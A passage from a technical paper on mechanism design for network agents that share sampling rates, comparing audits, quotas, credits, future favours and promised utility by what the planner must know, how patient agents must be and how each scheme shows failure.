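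Audits would also help some agents that are too impatient to keep to a fixed rate. A saves more per round when its rate can follow its cost, so it keeps to the agreement if δ is at least about 0.59, compared with 0.75 for the fixed rate. The previous section's escape clause needs no audits and works for δ as low as about 0.45, but it leaves B worse off.

### From one item to a sampling rate

The credit auctions in Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer's second paper, Lin and colleagues' tokens, Csóka's bound and AdaAudit all concern one indivisible item per round. Onyeze and colleagues allow several shareable goods, and in Athey and Bagwell's model firms divide a market. Only Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem covers decisions in general, but it requires the planner to choose from a finite list of rates.

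A designer could apply the one-item results to sampling by making the item a right to sample fast for one round, but the bounds carry over only if several further assumptions hold.

The 63 per cent and 1.283 guarantees assume that an agent that loses does not care who wins. This is false on a shared network. In the quota example, each of A's fast rounds harms B by 0.26. An auction would ignore this harm and give fast rounds to the agent that wants them most. The designer can limit the harm by using the joint optimum to decide how many fast rounds to offer, but the guarantees do not cover what remains.

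The value of winning a round must also not depend on earlier rounds. This assumption is a reasonable approximation if rounds are long enough for average ages to settle. It fails when the item is a single slot on a collision channel, because an agent that has just sent an update needs the next slot less. Auctioning longer blocks of slots would reduce the problem.

Finally, in these models the planner hands over the item and nobody can take it by force. Sampling agents choose their own rates, so the threat of punishment must still deter agents from sampling fast when they don't have the right to. The agents must also be able to tell the fast rate from the slow one. With the test from the section on noisy measurements, B needs about 38 hours of data to distinguish a rate of 1.16 from 0.90, twice as long as it needs to detect cheating at 1.41.

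The table compares the instruments for a designer whose first test shows that knowing the costs is worth the trouble.

| Instrument | What the planner must know | Patience needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quotas** | The odds of each cost | High: δ of about 0.97 per round in the ten-round example | Agents use up their fast rounds early in every period |
| **Future favours** | The possible costs, how long they last, and who sampled at which rate | Enough to wait for repayment, so more when costs change slowly | One agent keeps claiming a low cost and its debts pile up |
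| **Promised utility** | The full odds of every agent's values | Enough for promises about later rounds to matter | Promises grow beyond what later rounds can deliver |
| **Credits** | Each agent's fair share; for Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer's first scheme, also the odds | High: agents must value late rounds almost as much as early ones | Agents run out of credits early or finish with many unspent |
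| **Audits** | No odds, but a way to verify a claim afterwards | Moderate: δ of 0.6 if the planner audits a third of fast rounds in the example | Audits keep finding lies, or agents keep objecting to the estimates |
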